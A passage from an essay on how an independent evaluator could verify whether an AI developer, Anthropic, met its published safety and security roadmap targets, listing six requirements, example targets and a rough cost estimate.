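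Checking whether a developer met its targets should be easier than checking its claims about risk. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, worries that people are discussing audits before anyone knows how to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies don't make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify. Her objection is strong for a claim that a model won't seek control, but much weaker for a claim that a document existed by a certain day.

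A useful check would need six things:

1. **A fixed copy of every target.** The evaluator keeps the original wording and date, including any text missing from the public version.
2. **A test of completion that the company writes in advance.** "A strong majority" of security improvements, for instance, would need a list and a number.
3. **The underlying evidence.** This means the finished work, file histories and test records, as well as private conversations with staff whom the evaluator chooses.
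4. **Authority to examine any target.** Postponed and retired targets have to be included, or the company could limit the check to its successes.
5. **A right to publish a verdict on a set day.** The choices could be "met", "met late", "partly met", "not met" and "not enough evidence to tell".
6. **Independence from the managers being judged.** Someone else should choose and pay the evaluator, and a second evaluator should occasionally repeat the work.

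Confidential information would hinder verification less than it hinders risk reviews, because the evaluator could usually publish the verdict without publishing the evidence. Four of Anthropic's targets illustrate this.

| Anthropic's target | What the evaluator would inspect | What it could publish safely |
|---|---|---|
| Data retention report | The report and its file history | Whether the report was finished by March 29 and covers the promised subjects |
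| Secure environment, Phase 1 | The inventory and any analysis of costs and timelines | Whether the work includes physical controls and a finished analysis |
| Automated red-teaming | Submissions and scoring records | Who scored them, and whether the system had seen successful human attempts |
| Security improvements due July 1, 2027 | The list of improvements and tests of the completed ones | The number completed, out of the total |

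An independent evaluator would still have to use judgement in some cases, such as when deciding whether the "high assurance" of Anthropic's inference verification prototype meets a promise of proof. If the evaluator disagreed with the company, it could publish its reasons.

Independent verification would probably be manageable. If each of the six targets due by October 1 took two people a week to check, the work would take 12 person-weeks, or two weeks for a team the size of METR's at Anthropic. An evaluator with less time could check a random half of the targets reported as complete. If its checks were reliable, a company hiding a miss would face a 50% chance of detection, which is above the one-third level at which honesty became the better choice for the company in the simple model of reporting.

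Anthropic could arrange this without changing its policy. The Trust could request an outside review of the next Risk Report, due by the end of February 2027, and ask the reviewer to check the part about the Roadmap. Four of the five current goals will have reached their deadlines by January 15.
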